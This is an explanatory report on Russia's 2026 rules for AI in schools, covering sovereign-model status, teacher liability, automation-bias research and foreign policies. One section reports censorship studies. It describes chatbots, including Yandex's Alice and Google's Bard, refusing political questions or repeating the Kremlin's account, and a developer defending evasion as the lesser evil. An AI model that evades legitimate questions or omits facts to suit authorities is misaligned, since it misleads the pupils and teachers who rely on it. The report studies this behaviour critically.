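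A model built on a foreign one could qualify as national but never as sovereign. In 2025, for example, Yandex said that it had trained YandexGPT 5 Pro starting from Qwen, a model that the Chinese company Alibaba lets anyone download. Sber said that it had trained GigaChat 3, released in November 2025, from scratch, which would support an application for sovereign status. Either company may have changed its methods since.

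The digital minister, Maksut Shadaev, describes a sovereign model as one created entirely with Russian technology. If that included the chips, probably no current model would qualify, because Russian companies train their large models on foreign processors. Shadaev expects at least two sovereign models in the spring, so his definition presumably covers the model and its training but not the chips.

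The rule on data centres is separate from the rules on who made the model. If a Russian company downloads an open Chinese model and runs it on a server in Moscow, teachers' requests stay in Russia, but the model is still foreign until a Russian developer adapts it and obtains national status for it.

### How the law came about

The first version of the bill would have regulated the whole AI market, according to *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026), a client note from the law firm Pepeliaev Group. By 22 June the government had cut it to 13 articles that applied only to large models, as Мироненко (2026) reported in *Законопроект о регулировании ИИ в России кардинально сократили и упростили*. The government submitted the bill on 25 June, the State Duma held the first reading on 7 July and passed it the next day, and Putin signed it on 26 July as Federal Law 243-FZ. Its main provisions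 took effect on 1 September.

The law lets the government decide where people may use only sovereign or national models, and list exceptions, but it doesn't itself require schools to use Russian models. Officials have named different fields. In June the office of Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko mentioned critical infrastructure, meaning systems whose failure could do serious harm, Российская газета reported. On 7 August Ведомости reported that education and public services would come first.

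In early September, according to Antipov, the government was considering a preference for Russian models in schools, preschools, public administration and several other sensitive fields. It hadn't decided by 26 September, when the Ministry of Education publicised its recommendations, so the ministry was advising teachers to follow a preference that might later become a rule. On 6 October, Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin again named critical infrastructure among the fields reserved for sovereign models, according to Прайм's *Правительство определит сферы применения суверенных моделей ИИ* (2026).

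Antipov's *Российский ИИ по обязанности* (2026) reported the latest position on 26 November, citing Shadaev's remarks about a strategy session with the prime minister. The digital ministry wants to make sovereign and national models compulsory, with some exceptions, in education, health care, public administration and critical infrastructure. Organisations that use a sovereign model could run an open foreign one alongside it. Some participants wanted to allow only sovereign models, while others wanted to let organisations install free foreign models and train them further. The government has yet to decide.

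A rule limiting schools to sovereign models would exclude any model that a Russian company built on a foreign one. If Yandex's current models are built this way, teachers could lose one of the two best-known Russian services as well as the foreign ones.

### How a model would get its status

The day after Shadaev's remarks were reported, the digital ministry published draft rules for awarding the two statuses. They have four steps, according to Sostav:

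1. A laboratory checks the model against the law and the "cultural context". The ministry proposes giving this job to the Institute for System Programming of the Russian Academy of Sciences.
2. The developer applies to the digital ministry, which checks the documents and sends them to the security agencies for approval.
3. A government commission on digital development makes the decision.
4. The ministry enters the model in a register, which it intends to make public.

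The register would let teachers look up which models count, which they can't do at present. But it would list models rather than the services teachers use, so it wouldn't help a teacher whose lesson-planning website doesn't name the model it runs on.

A compulsory rule wouldn't apply to every school at once. Information systems that already use large models are exempt until 1 September 2032, provided that they process and store data in Russia. This exemption could cover a regional gradebook platform that already runs on an open Chinese model. It is less clear whether the rule would apply to a teacher who uses a public chatbot to plan lessons at home, since Interfax gives government information systems as the example of a sensitive area. The law creates no new offences or penalties, so a breach would have consequences only under existing legislation.

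### The school model promised for September 2027

The Ministry of Education is developing an AI model specifically for schools. Alexei Morozov, an informatics teacher from the Tver region and a laureate of the 2026 Teacher of the Year contest, proposed the idea to Putin, who supported it. On 9 October, RIA Novosti reported Kravtsov as saying that the ministry had decided to go ahead and was choosing a technology partner.

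On 11 November Kravtsov promised the model by the end of the school year. He said that it would contain verified, reliable information and that the ministry would test it before deciding whether to introduce it (Церковный, 2026, *Первую российскую суверенную нейросеть для образования представят до конца учебного года*). By 6 December the date had moved to September 2027. Kravtsov told РИА Новости that the ministry was building the model with Sber and the digital ministry on the president's instructions. The delay makes little difference to schools, because they are closed over the summer, but not every teacher will necessarily have access in September.

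"Verified information" would reduce some errors, because a model that draws on approved textbooks is less likely to invent a date or include material from next year's programme. But it can still apply a correct rule to the wrong case, as the chatbot did when it attributed the privileges of Peter the Great's officers to his civil servants, so teachers will have to check its output too.

### What teachers can use now

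For most teachers, a Russian service means Sber's GigaChat or Yandex's assistant Alice. Both can write and adapt texts, answer questions and generate images. In 2025 both companies offered individuals a free version and charged businesses that built products on their models, so a teacher could prepare ordinary worksheets without paying.

Sber also sells more specialised tools through its education company. Svetlana Antonova, a methodologist there, presents them in her slides for teachers, *Методический арсенал* (2026). One is a "task laboratory", in which a teacher writes exercises or has the AI generate them, sends them to pupils by link and gets the answers marked automatically. The AI can turn one example into a series of similar tasks with different stories. The slides give no prices and no evidence of the tools' effect on learning.

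The laboratory includes an assistant for pupils that asks leading questions until the pupil finds the solution, rather than giving the answer. It resembles the tutor in the Turkish experiment, which avoided the harm caused by the plain chatbot. If the assistant works as described, it is a better choice for homework than GigaChat's ordinary chat window, although both come from Sber.

However, pupils can register in the laboratory, and the teacher then sees each pupil's mistakes, number of attempts and time spent on each answer. This means a company holds a detailed record of each registered child. Another tool in the slides reports how talk was distributed during a lesson, how fast people spoke and in what emotional tone, which presumably requires a recording of the class. The rules on consent apply to both tools, even though they are Russian.

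The ministry also gives priority to state educational systems, but the published accounts don't name an AI tool inside any of them. The government had already promised digital assistants for teachers, pupils and parents in a strategy of December 2021. To follow this part of the advice, a teacher has to check what her region's platform offers and ask which company's model it uses.

### Which foreign services are open to Russians

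As of 2025, the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all left Russia off the lists of places where they offered their chatbots. People get round this by using a VPN, which hides their location, or by buying access from resellers. A teacher who does so risks losing her account without warning, possibly in the middle of a term.

Chinese services were easier to reach, as Russians could open DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen without a VPN in 2025. According to its privacy policy, DeepSeek stored users' data in China, which rules it out for handling information about pupils.

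These restrictions have had limited effect on teenagers, if Kravtsov is right that pupils use mainly foreign models.

### How the models compare

Russian officials don't present Russian models as the best available. Shadaev said large companies point to free open models, which are sometimes more capable than Russian ones. Tserkovny's report on the minister's forecast for the spring lists the keywords "6–8 month lag" and "shortage of GPUs", the processors used to train AI. A lag that long would mean that today's Russian models match the leading models of last spring.

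Developers report better results for their own models. When Sber released GigaChat 2 in March 2025, it said the largest version ranked first on MERA, a set of tests in Russian. But Sber's researchers had helped create MERA, and the models of early 2025 are now several generations old, so this result is of little use to a teacher choosing a service today.

For school work, a lag of some months may not matter much, because a slightly older model can still write good enough questions on quadratic equations. The gap matters more for a grade 10 pupil who wants to analyse a week of sensor readings, because the newest models do long technical tasks much more reliably. If a Russian developer has trained its model on more Russian textbooks and examination papers, the model may also have an advantage that general tests don't measure.

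A teacher can learn more from a small test of her own than from a ranking. She could give two services the same five requests on topics she knows well, check the answers against the textbook and count the mistakes. The test may show that one model keeps confusing the grade 8 and grade 9 programmes, though five requests are too few to establish which model is better overall.

### Data, sanctions and the domestic industry

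Supporters of the preference say that it keeps data under Russian law. Roskomnadzor can inspect and fine a Russian company that mishandles pupils' data, but it has little power over a company in California. This mainly supports using Russian servers, however, because pupils' data has the same protection if a Russian company runs a Chinese model in Moscow. The 2032 exemption is consistent with this, since it depends only on where systems process and store their data.

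The argument from sanctions has a similar limit. A foreign company can close Russian accounts overnight, which would disrupt any school that had built its lessons around the service, but nobody can switch off a model that a Russian company has already downloaded. Over time, foreign developers may stop publishing their best models, and Russia would then need people who can train new ones. Even they would depend on imported chips, so sanctions can still hold back new sovereign models.

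Support for domestic developers is the argument that requires the models to be Russian. Shadaev says developers need demand and income to invest in better technology. He also thinks that running Russian and foreign models on the same tasks would show where the Russian ones fall short and push their makers to improve. This is a sensible case for buying some Russian AI and letting schools compare it with alternatives, but a weaker one for requiring schools to use it, because developers have less reason to improve if their customers can't switch.

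Schools are also an unlikely source of income for developers if most teachers use free chatbots. Developers do gain users there, and pupils who grow up with one company's assistant may keep using it as adults. Income is more likely to come from state contracts.

### Who benefits from the preference

Those contracts may go to only a few companies. In August, Sostav described the requirements as restricting national status to developers with full control over a model's key components, which favours companies that can afford large technical teams. CNews concluded that many AI companies would not qualify. РАПСИ reports that the Duma rejected two amendments, one that would have given small and medium-sized businesses a simpler route to national status and one that would have created state computing facilities for training such models. By 17 July, before Putin had signed the law, the Association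 of European Businesses had a memo, *Закон о поддержке развития технологий ИИ* (2026), for company heads and lawyers on the law's antitrust risks.

Sber is building the ministry's school model and is among the partners Kravtsov named for training teachers, and its education company sells them tools. The ministry may have good reasons for choosing Sber, which is one of the few Russian companies able to train a large model, but neither of РИА Новости's reports on the school model explains how it made the choice between 9 October and 6 December. A smaller company with a better tool for teaching chemistry, for example, would have to compete with Sber after Sber had helped to train the teachers.

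### State influence over answers

Both categories of model have to pass a check against "traditional spiritual and moral values". Grigorenko said the aim was to give Russian AI "its own color", in Interfax's translation. Teachers already have to choose material that fits these values, but they make that judgement themselves, in view of the class. A laboratory and the security agencies would approve a model in advance. Sostav doesn't describe the questions the laboratory would ask or the answers that would fail.

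In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), Sander Noels and colleagues asked 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia for information about political figures, in all six official languages of the United Nations. They distinguished refusals from answers that left out or played down important facts. They found that both kinds of censorship were widespread but mostly aimed at the developer's home audience, which for a Russian model includes Russian schoolchildren.

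In a smaller test published in January 2026, the research project Policy Genome put seven questions about Russia's war in Ukraine to several chatbots in English, Ukrainian and Russian. Yandex's Alice declined to answer in English, and in Russian it mostly gave the Kremlin's version of events. Seven questions are too few to estimate reliably how often Alice repeats the Kremlin's version, but the difference between languages is hard to explain by chance.

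Foreign chatbots also leave some political questions unanswered. Aleksandra Urman and Mykola Makhortykh found that Google's Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, consistently refused to answer questions about Putin asked in Russian. Chinese chatbots avoid subjects that are sensitive in China, such as the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square.

Russian developers have been fairly open about why their models evade sensitive questions. Alexander Krainov, who was in charge of AI development at Yandex, said in 2023 that evasion was the lesser evil, because a bad answer could get the service banned. GigaChat shows users a stock message saying that its developer may limit conversations on sensitive topics to avoid errors and misinterpretation.

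Some teachers may welcome the Russian models' caution. Public statements that "discredit" the armed forces have been illegal in Russia since 2022, so a teacher who reads out a foreign chatbot's account of the war could be fined. Teachers can also easily notice when a model refuses to answer, and use the textbook instead.

Omissions are harder to catch than false statements. If a teacher asks for a page on Soviet agriculture in the early 1930s, a model might produce an accurate text about tractors, collective farms and grain exports that leaves out the famine. Every sentence would pass her fact check, and checking the text against the school programme would reveal the gap only if she remembered that the famine belonged there. Giving the same request to a model from another country is one of the quickest ways to notice what is missing. An open foreign model on a Russian server would work as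 well for this as a foreign service.

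## Who answers for the consequences

The recommendations leave the final decision to the teacher on worksheets, pupils' requests for help, suspicious essays, marks and the choice of chatbot, and make her responsible for the consequences. However, under Russian law teachers can be punished or held financially liable in fewer cases than the ministry's wording suggests.

### What the minister said

The broadest statement of the principle, published in Российская газета on 26 September, is that the final decision is always the teacher's, "as is responsibility for the consequences of using AI". The passage looks like a quotation from Kravtsov, but the quotation marks don't match. The newspaper quotes him on teachers' need for guidance, closes the quotation and names him. The next paragraph, which ends with the line on responsibility, has a closing quotation mark but no opening one. Either the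 newspaper left out the opening mark and the whole paragraph is Kravtsov's, or it added the closing mark by mistake and the paragraph is its own summary.

The line on responsibility is probably Kravtsov's. The same paragraph calls AI a helper for the teacher, not a replacement, and Lenta.ru, citing Izvestia, attributed that idea to him on the same day. But Lenta.ru doesn't include the line on responsibility, so there isn't enough support to quote it as his exact words.

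The principle doesn't depend on him, as Говорит Москва had reported twelve days earlier that responsibility for the *result* stays with the teacher. That claim is narrower, because the result is a worksheet or a mark, while the consequences could include a leak at an AI company the teacher has never dealt with. The ministry's press service also told РИА Новости that teachers must check whatever pupils make with AI, which suggests that teachers answer for some material they didn't ask for.

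### What liability means in Russian law

The Russian word *ответственность* means both responsibility in the everyday sense and legal liability. Four kinds of liability could matter in a school.

| Kind | Who bears it | Main basis | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disciplinary | The teacher | Labour Code | A remark, a reprimand or, on limited grounds, dismissal |
| Administrative | Usually the school or its head, sometimes the teacher | Code of Administrative Offences | A fine |
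| Civil | Usually the school, as employer | Civil Code | Compensation for the family |
| Material (employee to employer) | The teacher | Labour Code | Repayment of the school's loss, normally up to one month's average pay |

A school can discipline a teacher only if she failed, through her own fault, to perform a duty of her job. It must first ask her for a written explanation, give her two working days to provide one, and consider how serious the breach was. She can challenge the penalty before the labour inspectorate or in court.

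A teacher's duties come mainly from her contract, the school's internal acts and Article 48 of the education law. That article requires teachers to work at a high professional level, teach the approved programme in full and respect pupils' honour and dignity. It makes them liable for failing in these duties only in the cases and by the procedures set out in federal laws. A ministry's advice isn't a federal law, so it can't add a ground for punishing a teacher, whatever the minister said about consequences.

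The recommendations can still serve as evidence. "A high professional level" is vague, and a headteacher or judge needs something to measure it by. If a teacher hands out an AI worksheet without reading it, the head can cite the recommendations to show that a careful teacher would have checked it. A teacher who compared the draft with the textbook but missed an error can cite them to show that she did what the ministry expected. In both cases, the head or judge must still decide whether the teacher breached Article 48 or her contract.

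Families will normally claim against the school, because the Civil Code requires employers to compensate for harm their employees cause in the course of their work. The school may then try to recover the money from the teacher, up to the limit in the table unless a Labour Code exception applies, such as intentional harm. Russian courts have often refused to let employers recover administrative fines from staff, reasoning that a fine punishes the employer for its own offence.

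### Whether the developer answers for anything

The July 2026 law on large AI models seems to shift little liability to developers. It adds no penalties, and the published summaries contain no rule on who compensates people harmed by a model's answer.

The older rules offer a school little more. The Civil Code makes sellers and service providers strictly liable for some defects, but only where these harm a consumer's life, health or property, which a false sentence about Peter the Great does not do. Chatbot companies also usually warn in their terms of use that answers may be wrong and that users should check them, which is the ministry's position too.

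Russia handles responsibility for harm from AI differently in another setting. A law passed in 2024 requires companies that test AI under special exemptions from ordinary regulation to insure their liability for harm to other people. That requirement doesn't cover a public chatbot that a teacher uses to write a test.

### A false fact in a worksheet

If the teacher had missed the mistake about the Table of Ranks, and thirty pupils had learned that the lowest civil rank made a clerk's children noble, the head could ask her for an explanation under Article 48. A reprimand would be hard to defend if she had made one error and corrected it at the next lesson, because the school has to weigh how serious the error was, and textbooks contain errors too. The head would have a much stronger case if the teacher had handed out unread worksheets all term after the school had told her in writing to check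 them.

The family has no realistic claim for compensation, because a false belief about eighteenth-century nobility causes no loss a court could measure. The school answers to the education authorities for the quality of its teaching, but they are unlikely to take an interest in one worksheet.

An error in a test matters more, because it can lower a pupil's mark. Учительская газета reported in August 2026 on a poll that the textbook publisher Просвещение ran in its community on the social network VKontakte. The teachers who responded most often used AI to prepare tests and tasks that check pupils' knowledge (52%) and *контрольные*, or graded class tests (50%). A publisher's online followers aren't a representative sample of teachers, but many of those who responded evidently use AI where a wrong answer key would do the most harm.

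Suppose the key to such a test contains the error about the clerk's son. A pupil who wrote, correctly, that his children would not be noble loses a point. The remedy is to mark the test again, and a family whose request is refused can go to the school's dispute commission. The teacher can't defend the mark by saying the key came from a chatbot, because the mark is her decision.

### A leaked list of grades

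Suppose a teacher pastes the names and marks of 28 pupils into a public chatbot and shares the conversation with a colleague by link, and a parent later finds it through a search engine. The school has more to lose than the teacher. It is the operator of the data, so fines for processing without a legal basis fall on the school or the responsible official. A family can also claim compensation for moral harm, the Russian term for distress, without showing any financial loss.

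The teacher's position depends partly on what the school did beforehand. The personal data law calls for operators to inform staff who handle data of the rules or train them. If the school had her sign a ban on uploading marks, she broke a duty she knew about, and the head can discipline her. If the head only forwarded the recommendations to the staff chat, the teacher can reply that the school neglected its own duty.

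She could also be fined herself, because the Code of Administrative Offences has a separate offence for people who disclose protected information they received through their work. Dismissal is less certain. The Labour Code allows it for disclosing a legally protected secret, and expressly includes the personal data of another *employee*. Whether a list of pupils' marks counts as such a secret is debatable, so a school that dismissed her for disclosing one would risk losing in court.

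If the leak came from a break-in at the AI company, the company could also be liable. But the school would still have to explain to parents why the company had their children's names.

### A pupil wrongly accused of using AI

The boy wrote his *Oblomov* essay himself, but an AI detector flags it, and his teacher accepts the result and gives him a 2. What he can demand depends on what she does next.

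If the teacher only lowered the pupil's mark, the dispute is about assessment, and the commission can tell her to reconsider. If the school reprimanded the pupil under a rule it never adopted, it acted unlawfully. The Code of Administrative Offences sets fines for violating pupils' rights under education legislation at 50,000 to 100,000 roubles for a school and 10,000 to 30,000 for an official.

If the teacher called the boy a cheat in front of the class, his parents could sue to protect his honour and dignity. Such claims require a false, damaging statement of fact made to other people. An accusation made to the boy alone doesn't count if the teacher takes reasonable care to keep the conversation private, which is another reason to question pupils in private. "You didn't write this" is a statement of fact, whereas "this doesn't read like your other work" is closer to an opinion. The parents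 would normally sue the school, because the teacher spoke in the course of her work, though the head could discipline her for failing to respect the boy's dignity.

The ministry's warning about detectors would count against her, because she can't easily claim that any reasonable teacher would have trusted the program. For the same reason, she has little chance of shifting the blame to the detector's developer.

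In all three cases, then, the teacher risks her record and possibly her job, and the school pays most of the money.

### Why the teacher should decide

There is a good case for giving the teacher the final decision. She knows, for example, that the class hasn't reached quadratic equations or that a boy was in hospital in November. She also has the authority to change a mark. A family that disagrees with her can talk to her, but it can't get an explanation from the people who trained the model.

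Senator Artem Sheykin, first deputy chair of the Federation Council's committee on constitutional law, warned on 15 September that AI can get facts wrong and doesn't always allow for the particular class or pupil, according to Парламентская газета. He said that AI's analysis of results shouldn't automatically determine marks or teaching decisions, and that responsibility should remain with the teacher.

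But knowing the class and having authority over it only show that the teacher should *decide*. It is fair to blame her for a bad outcome only if she also had some control over what caused it. She doesn't choose how the model was trained, and she may soon lose the choice of model as well if the government makes sovereign or national models compulsory in education. She also has limited control over her teaching load, and so over how much time she has to check the model's output. If a region required its teachers to use a platform that kept mixing up the grade 8 and grade 9 programmes, it would be odd to reprimand each teacher who missed an error.

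### How well people catch AI errors

The principle also assumes that a competent person who checks AI output will usually find its errors. Researchers seem to have rarely tested this by planting errors in lesson materials and counting how many teachers notice them, so the best evidence comes from other professions.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists breast scans to assess, along with supposedly AI-generated suggestions, some of them deliberately wrong.

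| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped a good deal, but even the most experienced group misjudged more than half of the scans that came with a bad suggestion. A history teacher with a textbook has an easier job because she can look up the answer. Unless she checks every line, though, she first has to suspect that a sentence is wrong.

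Training doesn't reliably solve this. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half the doctors saw a chatbot's correct advice on six cases, and the others saw advice with errors in three of the six. The first group scored 85% on diagnostic reasoning, and the second scored 73%. This is a reason to test whether teachers who have taken the ministry's AI course find more errors than those who haven't.

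Business consultants had similar trouble. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants a problem that GPT-4 tended to answer convincingly but wrongly. About 84% of those working without AI solved it, compared with 70% of those given only GPT-4 and 60% of those also given a short introduction to using it.

Current models make far fewer mistakes than the ones in these studies, but people may check their output less carefully as a result. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, an earlier experiment with 181 recruiters, found that those with a better AI put in less effort and judged applications less accurately than those with a weaker one. Suppose a teacher uses 170 pieces of AI material a year. If 2% contain a serious error and she catches half of the errors, about 1.7 reach the class. If a better model halves the error rate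 but she relaxes and catches only a quarter, about 1.3 do. The pupils are slightly better off, but her checking now prevents far fewer errors, and she is still responsible for those she misses.

Workload makes the problem worse. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded in a 2010 review that people monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention, and that practice alone doesn't fix this for experts or beginners. A teacher checking tomorrow's test after six lessons, with exercise books still to mark, is in this position.

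The type of task also matters. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decisions, while tasks that involved creating something tended to show gains. These results give some support to letting teachers draft worksheets with AI, but they are a reason for caution about using it to decide who cheated or who is falling behind.

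One remedy, which takes only time, is for teachers to think for themselves before they consult the AI. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) found that people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the software made them do this, for example by having them give their own answer before they saw the AI's, though they liked these versions least. A teacher can work through her test before she opens the answer key, or form a view of an essay before she looks at a detector's score.

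### Reactions to the principle

There has been little public debate about the teacher's responsibility. Sheykin endorsed that responsibility, and the school heads and deputies who spoke about AI in 2026 mostly discussed homework and detectors. The press accounts of the recommendations quote no teachers' union or lawyer on who should be liable.

The ministry hasn't directly answered the objection about workload. In a one-sentence statement carried by РИА Новости on 2 October, it said that AI should give teachers clear tools and support so that they can use the technology thoughtfully. Kravtsov told Вести.ру on 20 November that the teacher's role would only grow. In another interview with the outlet on 26 November, he said that uncontrolled and chaotic use of AI lowers the quality of education and could degrade the whole system. If teachers are to control how AI is used, they will need time,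 which neither the ministry nor Kravtsov offered in these statements.

A 2022 amendment to the education law limits the paperwork that teachers must prepare to a list approved by the ministry, which makes it harder for schools to protect themselves by having teachers document every check. A headteacher could improve checking more by having two history teachers swap their AI-made tests before the pupils sit them, because a colleague who didn't write the request is more likely to question the sentence about the fourteenth class.

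## How other codes and countries answer the same questions

Since the spring of 2025, several other authorities have issued rules or advice on AI in schools. All leave important decisions to people, but they disagree about how old pupils should be before they use AI, who should check the software, and how much of this work individual teachers should do.

Russia already had a voluntary code. The ethical traffic light, apparently from November 2025, sorts uses of AI in education into red ones to rule out, yellow ones that need conditions and green ones that can make people more productive. A working group on the ethics of AI in education wrote it to illustrate a broader ethics code. The traffic light mentions research papers and code reviews, so the group probably had universities in mind as well as schools.

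In March 2026 Kazakhstan's national academy of education produced methodological recommendations, the same type of document as Russia's. *What Educators Should Consider When Using AI* (2026), a reprint of the education ministry's summary, gives their main points. A steering committee under China's Ministry of Education wrote the ministry's *Guide to Using Generative Artificial Intelligence in Primary and Secondary Schools* (2025).

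New York City announced its restrictions on 2 September 2026 in the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* contains the detailed policy. EU education ministers approved the Council of the European Union's *Conclusions du Conseil sur les enseignants à l'ère de l'intelligence artificielle (IA)* (2026) on 11 May. The agreed English version is the *Draft Council conclusions on teachers in the era of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026).

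| Document | Age or grade limit | Assessment | Pupils' data | Choice of service | Who decides | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia's recommendations | No independent use in grades 1–4 | No AI for pupils in attestation | Keep marks, work and personal details out | Russian models first | The teacher, who also answers for the consequences | Advice, partly repeating binding law |
| Russia's ethical traffic light | None; some uses depend on the pupil's skills | AI may check work against the teacher's criteria | No collecting of private details unrelated to teaching quality | Systems developed or tested for education | People, where a decision could do harm | Voluntary |
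| Kazakhstan | None in the ministry's summary | No full automation | No personal data in third-party services | ChatGPT and Gemini among the suggested tools | The teacher | Advice |
| China | No independent open-ended generation in primary school | No AI for pupils in exams; AI output can't be the verdict on a pupil | No personal data or exam questions | Local lists of permitted tools | Teachers and managers, with AI assisting | Guide, for local authorities to turn into rules |
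| New York City | No student-facing generative AI up to grade 8 | No AI grading | Privacy review and a signed agreement with the vendor | Approved tools only | Teachers and other qualified staff | Binding on the city's public schools |
| EU Council conclusions | None | AI may support feedback | Ask for guidance; EU data protection law applies anyway | Encourage EU-based tools | Teachers' professional judgement | Not binding |

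New York's policy is the only one of the six that binds schools as a whole, because the city runs them. The Chinese guide had much the same reception as the Russian recommendations. *Guideline to regulate use of artificial intelligence in schools* (Zou, 2025), published in China Daily, states that primary pupils "are prohibited" from using open-ended AI tools alone. The English translation of the guide states that they *should be* prohibited, which leaves schools and local authorities to impose the ban.

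### A sixth-grader who wants an explanation

In Russia, a sixth-grader who wants a chatbot to explain photosynthesis during a lesson may use one if his teacher agrees. In China, where sixth grade is normally part of primary school, the same student shouldn't use one by himself, though his teacher may use it as a classroom aid. In New York, he can't use one even if his teacher agrees, unless an exception applies, for example because he has a disability or is still learning English.

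The Kazakh summary mentions no age limit, so the limit presumably depends on the teacher and the service's terms. As of 2025, OpenAI required ChatGPT users to be at least 13.

The Chinese limit lasts two grades longer than the Russian one but covers less, because it applies only to open-ended generation. A program that sets arithmetic exercises and explains wrong answers could still be allowed. The guide also suggests that younger pupils talk to virtual characters in AI-generated picture books, which is hard to reconcile with the ban unless an adult is present or the characters follow a script.

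New York's moratorium runs for one school year and affects nearly 600,000 pupils, about two-thirds of the city's total. The youngest are in "2-K", the classes for two-year-olds. From grade 9, all pupils take two 45-minute lessons on how AI works and where it goes wrong, and up to 50,000 of them may join one of five pilots. A school may enter at most five classes in the pilots. Pupils may use Quill, a tool for close reading and argument, for no more than 15 minutes a week. They may use Edia, a mathematics tool in which they explain their reasoning, in class but not for homework.

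The three limits end at about ages 11, 12 and 14, in each case when pupils move to the next level of school, so China and New York may have had the same administrative reasons as Russia. In 2023 UNESCO, the United Nations education agency, suggested a minimum age of 13 for independent use, which matches none of the three.

### Permission based on skill

The traffic light has no grade limits for pupils. It allows them to have AI summarise a text, classify material, pick out the main points or collect sources on a topic, but only if they can already do the task without AI and can judge the result. The published accounts of the ministry's recommendations mention no such condition for the searches teachers may allow from grade 5.

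The traffic light also allows AI to show a pupil how to solve a problem if it doesn't give the finished answer and experts have judged that this help won't stop the pupil from learning an important skill. The tutor that gave hints in the Turkish experiment worked similarly, so on this point the voluntary code fits the research better than the ministry's scheme.

The idea is harder to apply, though, because a teacher of 28 pupils would have to know which of them can summarise a page, and the working group doesn't say which experts should judge the tools. A teacher could still use the idea when deciding whether to give the permission the ministry already requires. She might have the class summarise one chapter by hand, then let those who did it well compare their next summary with a chatbot's.

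The Chinese guide has a similar aim but a simpler rule, which is that pupils should consult good textbooks or authoritative sources before they ask AI for information.

### Marking, detectors and appeals

The documents differ more on whether AI may mark pupils' work than on whether pupils may use it in exams. In the traffic light, checking tests and texts with AI is green if the teacher supplies the criteria, but helping a teacher to check written work is yellow, so the same essay could fall under both. The Chinese committee lets AI grade homework and suggest an analysis, but wants people to stop treating its output as the conclusion. New York bars AI from all grading and from decisions on placement, promotion and graduation.

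New York's rule is the safest for pupils who are being marked, but it rules out software that could save teachers time. If software can reliably mark thirty spelling tests, a ban means the teacher has to mark them herself, with no obvious benefit to the pupils.

There is little disagreement about AI detectors, and the Russian ministry's warning about them is quite ordinary. The Chinese guide warns teachers against relying on them too much, and Belarusian guidance tells teachers not to conclude from a detector's result alone that a pupil cheated. The traffic light puts such checks in the yellow zone and requires teachers to consider other evidence.

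Two of the other documents cover matters missing from the published accounts of the Russian recommendations. According to the Kazakh summary, a teacher may set the task again if a pupil submits AI work as his own. Under the traffic light, AI software may supervise exams only if pupils have a transparent way to appeal. Pupils need the same protection when an AI detector flags their essays.

### Who checks what happens to the data

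The Russian, Chinese and Kazakh documents all tell teachers not to enter pupils' personal data into outside AI services. The Chinese document also covers exam questions, which a teacher could easily leak by asking a chatbot to proofread next week's test. The Belarusian guidance gives teachers an example in which "Pupil A" has made a mistake in a percentages problem, and advises them to switch off chat history where the service allows it.

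In New York, state law requires every vendor to sign an agreement on how it will handle pupils' information, explain what it collects and meet security standards. The school system then reviews the tool's privacy and security before a class can use it, and teachers can look up the result. Teachers still have to be careful, but they don't have to interpret a chatbot's privacy policy on their own. The review doesn't yet cover bias or whether the tool helps anyone learn, which is a large gap.

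The Chinese guide contains a contradiction much like the one in the Russian recommendations. Teachers must not enter personal information into AI tools, yet schools may use AI to analyse pupils' behaviour and results and to warn of psychological crises. Local authorities are supposed to draw up lists of permitted tools, which might resolve the contradiction if those tools keep the data in a protected system.

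The rules differ most on pupils' feelings. China's committee suggests that pupils confide in an AI assistant about anxiety, with guidance from teachers and parents. New York bans companion chatbots, which act as a friend or confidant, in every grade and leaves counselling to qualified staff. The traffic light allows AI to monitor a class's emotional state if the teacher and pupils consent and the system identifies nobody. An EU school that did this could break the law, because since February 2025 the AI Act has banned systems that infer emotions from faces or voices in education, except for medical or safety reasons.

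### How unusual the preference for Russian models is

The aim behind Russia's preference is not unusual. The Council of the European Union calls it critical to reduce dependence on AI developed outside Europe, including in education, and wants more EU-based tools "in line with Union values and interests". Russia's condition on values also looks less exceptional in light of that wording, but the EU text does not propose having a laboratory or security agency check a model's answers.

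The Chinese guide has no clause on domestic models and hardly needs one, because OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in mainland China and public chatbots there generally have to register with the state. New York may have little need for one either, since all five pilots use American products.

Russia's neighbours offer a clearer contrast. Kazakhstan's recommendations give teachers ready-made scenarios for using foreign services. Orda.kz's *ChatGPT Among AI Tools Recommended for School Lessons in Kazakhstan* lists Google's NotebookLM, Google Lens and the design service Canva among them. In Belarus, Russia's closest ally, an education ministry agency has approved GigaChat and YandexGPT, but also the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen and several American tools. One of these, Brisk Teaching, is also in New York's pilots.

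The Russian recommendations differ mainly in whom they ask to act. They ask teachers themselves to put a Russian model first, while the EU conclusions address governments and the European Commission, which can fund developers or change how schools buy software. A member state can still make its own choice. In February 2025, Estonia and OpenAI announced that pupils in grades 10 and 11 would get a version of ChatGPT for education.

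The traffic light's red zone suggests a better test for a classroom, because it includes AI systems that weren't developed or tested for education with children's ages and psychology in mind. This test would rule out some Russian services and admit some foreign ones. A strict reading might exclude the ordinary chatbots that most teachers use, but the working group lists public generative systems among the possible tools for education, so it can't have meant to ban them all.

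### What teachers answer for elsewhere

New York's principle is similar to Russia's but narrower. Teachers there "remain responsible for the quality, accuracy, and appropriateness of what they produce", which would include a worksheet with a false sentence about Peter the Great, while the Russian principle covers "the consequences of using AI". New York teachers also work with tools that the school system has already reviewed, and they can't let AI mark essays.

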